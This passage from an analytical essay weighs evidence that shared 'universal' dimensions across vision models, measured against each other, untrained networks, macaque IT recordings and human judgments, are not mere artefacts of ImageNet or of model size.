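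The result for the CLIP models is more informative, though the comparison is lenient. Seven models drawn at random from the 162 usually differ in architecture and objective, while the seven CLIP models share both, so we would expect the CLIP models' scores to be closer together even if the training images had a moderate effect. Two models could also have the same average universality but share different dimensions with the rest.

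The Taskonomy networks provide some evidence that training images do matter. These ResNet-50s learned different tasks from a single set of images of building interiors. Their average universality was between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the type of task, compared with a median of 0.22 over all the models. Mahner and colleagues attribute the low scores to the narrow tasks. However, even the networks that learned to recognise objects or scenes averaged only about 0.12, so the narrow range of images is at least as plausible a reason.

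The larger problem is the set of models that defines universality. According to the paper's own list, 89 of the 162 models, or 55%, learned from ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k. The names of three others suggest that they were fine-tuned on it. Suppose that a dimension exists in every one of the 89 models and in none of the rest, and that it matches as well as the median ceiling allows. Each of the 89 models has 88 counterparts among the other 161, so the dimension's score would be

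0.84 × 88 / 161 = 0.46

That is higher than the scores of the food and plant dimensions and not far below the maximum of 0.54. So in principle, a dimension could rank among the most universal and still be a product of ImageNet.

Two results make this extreme case unlikely as a general explanation. The AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on Open Images nearly tied, and among the 101 models with a known ImageNet accuracy, accuracy had essentially no rank correlation with universality (−0.04). If universal dimensions came mainly from fitting ImageNet well, one might expect the models that fit it best to have more of them.

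The universal dimensions follow object categories, which models could have learned from ImageNet's class list or from a real division of the world into food, plants and animals. Mahner and colleagues predicted each dimension's loadings from WordNet, the source of ImageNet's categories, and separately from BERT, a language model. Dimensions that were predicted more accurately tended to be more universal, with a correlation of 0.68 for WordNet and 0.62 for BERT. WordNet's small advantage is at most weak evidence that ImageNet's categories shaped the dimensions, especially since THINGS is itself a collection of object categories.

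A better check would be to rescore the ImageNet models' dimensions against only the models that learned from other data. This needs no new training, because Mahner and colleagues have published the dimensions of all 162 models. Averaging over all 73 non-ImageNet models would be misleading, because they include the Taskonomy networks, which match poorly with everything. A fairer reference group would be the 25 CLIP, SLIP and SEER models that learned from large web collections, excluding the three SEER models fine-tuned on ImageNet. If a food dimension kept its score against these 25, it would depend little on ImageNet, but a fall from 0.30 to 0.05 would suggest that it came from ImageNet.

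### Untrained networks agree with one another

Mahner and colleagues also ran their method on random noise, on raw pixels and on networks with random weights, one for each of 79 architectures. Average universality was:

| What they scored | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The 162 models | 0.030 |
| Main directions of variation in the pixels | The 162 models | 0.031 |
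| Untrained networks | The 162 models | 0.047 |
| Untrained networks | One another | 0.223 |
| The 162 models | One another | 0.196 |

Untrained networks share dimensions with one another about as much as trained networks do, even though they have learned nothing. A random network still transforms an image in a way that depends on its architecture and on the statistics of the photographs, and many random networks evidently do so in similar ways. But untrained networks share hardly any dimensions with trained ones (third row). Training replaces the original dimensions with different ones, which trained networks also share with one another.

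Each average depends on which models are compared, so the similarity of the two averages does not show that training adds no agreement. The 162 models include depth estimators, edge detectors and denoisers, which lower their average, whereas the random networks are alike in having no task.

The comparison shows that agreement within a group is weak evidence of universality by itself. A survey of untrained networks alone would have found "universal" dimensions that no trained network uses. For the trained models, the low score of 0.047 is good evidence that their shared dimensions come from training, but it doesn't show whether training on any photographs would produce them or only training on photographs selected as ImageNet's were.

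### Shared dimensions are not the most important ones

Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation between how universal a dimension is and how much it contributes to a model's representation, which suggests that universal concepts are not the foundation of every model. They removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining 49 reconstructed the model's similarity matrix. The correlation between this loss and universality was 0.01 over all 8,100 dimensions, and the median correlation within single models was 0.08.

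For the USAE, by contrast, the correlation between importance and co-firing was 0.63 over all entries. The two results differ for at least two reasons.

The USAE figure compares an entry's energy with its number of co-fires, both of which rise when the entry fires more often. The squared cosine doesn't depend on firing frequency in this way because it ignores the overall size of the loadings, and the shuffling corrects for dimensions that are high on many photographs.

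The decompositions also differ in how they treat features specific to one model. The USAE has one dictionary for three models, and its loss favours entries that help to reconstruct all three. A feature that is important in DINOv2 but not in the others reduces only one of the three error terms, so it is less likely to get a high-energy entry. When each model has its own 50 dimensions, shared features have no such advantage.

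The near-zero correlation therefore probably describes the models better, at least for broad features of whole images. It suggests that the USAE's link between importance and universality is due in large part to the measure and the training loss. It also means that a shared dictionary could be perfectly universal and still miss much of what each model represents. What it missed would be hard to study, because raters could find no theme in most of the least universal dimensions.

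### Monkeys and people as an outside check

Models may share photographs, labels and training recipes, so agreement among them is limited evidence that a concept is universal. Comparing models with animals and people provides an outside check. A macaque has never learned ImageNet's class list, so a dimension that exists only because of that list should be of little use in predicting its brain activity.

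Mahner and colleagues used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two macaques that had viewed the same 22,248 photographs. IT is a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects. For each model, they fitted a regression from its 50 dimensions to the activity at each of 298 recording sites, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity on photographs left out of the fit. Models with more universal dimensions predicted the recordings better. Across models, the correlation between universality and prediction accuracy was 0.74.

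The human data consist of about 4.6 million judgments in which a person saw three objects and chose the odd one out. A model's choice is the object left over after pairing the two that are most similar on the model's dimensions. Average universality correlated at 0.76 with how often models agreed with people.

Correlations across models call for caution because a third factor could produce them. A network trained only to remove noise from pictures of rooms will probably have little in common with other models and predict the brain badly. A few dozen such networks could create a strong correlation even if universal dimensions had no special role. The problem appears in the untrained networks, whose universality, measured among themselves, correlated at 0.67 with agreement with human judgments even though their average accuracy was 35%, compared with 33% expected by chance. The corresponding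 correlation for the macaque recordings was only 0.06, so they are the more convincing of the two checks.

A comparison within each model avoids the problem. Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into the 25 most universal and the 25 least. The more universal half predicted IT activity significantly better. It also matched 42% of human choices, while the other half matched 37%. Guessing would match 33%, so the more universal half's advantage over chance was about twice the other half's.

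They also considered whether these results simply reflect object categories, which monkeys, people and models might share for separate reasons. After they adjusted for how closely each model's dimensions follow the categories, the correlation with IT remained at 0.76 and the correlation with human judgments fell to 0.58. They also examined nine models given extra training to match human similarity judgments. Universality rose in eight of them, from 0.203 to 0.258 on average.

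Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reached a similar result when they compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data to human functional MRI recordings. The dimensions that best matched the brain were those that recurred across networks. Reducing each network to fewer than 10 of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

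This supports a common core, but a very small one. Functional MRI pools the activity of many neurons in each measurement, so ten broad dimensions may be enough to describe what it can detect, even if the brain and the networks share many finer features. The two surveys are also less independent than they seem, because Bonner co-wrote both.

The shared half of each model predicts a monkey's neurons better than the other half does, which counts against the strongest sceptical claim, that most of what models share is an accident of ImageNet. But this evidence concerns averages over broad dimensions, so a dictionary could contain hundreds of narrow entries that depend on ImageNet without weakening these correlations.

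### Whether agreement on one dataset predicts agreement on another

Thasarathan and colleagues measured agreement mainly on ImageNet photographs. Some dictionaries have also been tested on a few other collections, but Ciernik and colleagues (2024) studied more systematically how similarity between models varies with the dataset, using 64 vision models and 23 datasets (*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*).

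They computed the linear CKA of every pair of models on each dataset. The 64 models form 2,016 pairs, so each dataset yields a list of 2,016 scores. They then correlated the lists from every two datasets. A high correlation means that the pairs of models that are most alike on one dataset are also most alike on the other. The correlation does not depend on how high the scores are overall, so it would still be 1 if every pair scored 0.3 lower on medical scans than on holiday photographs.

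The average correlation was 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124), so agreement on one dataset is a useful but imperfect guide to relative agreement on another. The correlation was strongest between datasets of varied natural photographs and weakest for aircraft and for two medical datasets, of retinas and of tissue samples, which had little in common with almost any other dataset.

How the models were trained made the clearest difference to whether their relative similarity held across image datasets. It held best for pairs of self-supervised models and worst for pairs of one model trained on captions and one trained on class labels. SigLIP and the ViT in the USAE are a pair of the second kind. Their agreement is the hardest to explain by shared training photographs, which makes it important evidence against the sceptic's view, but it is also the type of agreement that is least safe to extrapolate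 from ImageNet to other images.

Ciernik and colleagues found that the size of the training dataset mattered less than the training objective, but they could not cleanly separate the two. None of their caption-trained models were trained on ImageNet, and all the models trained on ImageNet-21k used labels. Of the 64 models, 46 were trained on some version of ImageNet.

To isolate the effect of the training images, the study compared four convolutional architectures, each available in a version trained on ImageNet-1k and a version trained on the scenes of Places365. The ranking of network pairs by similarity was more consistent across datasets for the scene networks than for the ImageNet networks. The suggested reason is that a narrower domain leaves fewer ways to solve the task. But four networks form only six pairs, so the correlations between rankings are very noisy. More stable rankings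 also wouldn't mean that the scene networks are more alike.

In one group made up mainly of supervised models, similarity was high on photographs of pets and low on ImageNet, although classifiers trained on ImageNet might be expected to look most alike on its own photographs. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's many classes and rich backgrounds allow networks to succeed in different ways, for example by relying on different cues. Testing on ImageNet therefore does not inflate every measure of agreement. Pets are a less neutral comparison than they seem, though, because ImageNet includes many dog breeds, and training on them teaches classifiers to detect much the same features.

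### Scores that grow with the size of the model

Another difficulty is that some similarity scores rise simply because models are large. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, identifies two causes.

The first is width, the number of features in a layer. Suppose that two unrelated models each have d uncorrelated features and that we compare them on n images. Any two features will show a small correlation by chance, with a square of about 1/n. There are d² pairs of features, so these accidents add up, and CKA comes out at roughly

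CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

For a width of 768 and 1,024 images, the similarity score is 0.43, even though the models have nothing in common. With 10,000 images, it falls to 0.07. Features in real models are correlated with one another, which makes this effect smaller but doesn't reverse it.

The second cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs of layers, and two 24-layer models give 576. The best of 576 chance results tends to be higher than the best of 144.

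Gröger and colleagues measured the similarity of 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Before correction, every type of similarity score rose with the language model's ability. They then applied their shuffling correction to the whole procedure, including the search for the best layer. The correlation between score and ability fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures how well one representation can be rotated onto another, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. The overlap expected by chance is only about 10 in 1,023, whatever the width of the model.

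The surveys of vision models are less exposed to these problems. Mahner and colleagues reduced every model to 50 dimensions, used a single layer and corrected for chance using shuffled photographs. They found almost no correlation between the number of parameters and universality (0.08). Ciernik and colleagues did not correct their CKA scores in this way, but they compared single layers on up to 10,000 images per dataset, so chance should add little to the scores except for the widest models or the smallest datasets.

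High global scores can mislead in other ways too. In a study of robust ImageNet classifiers, Klabunde and colleagues compared the images on which two models gave the same answer with those on which they disagreed. Three of the four similarity measures gave higher similarity on the images where the models disagreed. Only the measure based on nearest neighbours gave higher similarity where they agreed, as expected, and the difference was small.

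After correction, the models still agree on which images belong together, but not on the distances between them, even between close neighbours. This is a weak form of agreement, as Shi and colleagues point out, but it may be enough for a shared dictionary. An entry for dog faces requires each model to put dog faces near one another, but the models don't have to agree on how far dogs are from lorries.

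The comparison with language models also bears on ImageNet, because models trained only on text cannot have learned their neighbours from ImageNet's photographs. Language could shape a vision model through labels and captions, but DINOv2 learned from images alone. Some of the neighbour agreement therefore probably reflects the things in the pictures. Like the result for the 50 dimensions, though, the agreement is an average over many images, so we can't use it to determine which dictionary entries would remain without ImageNet.
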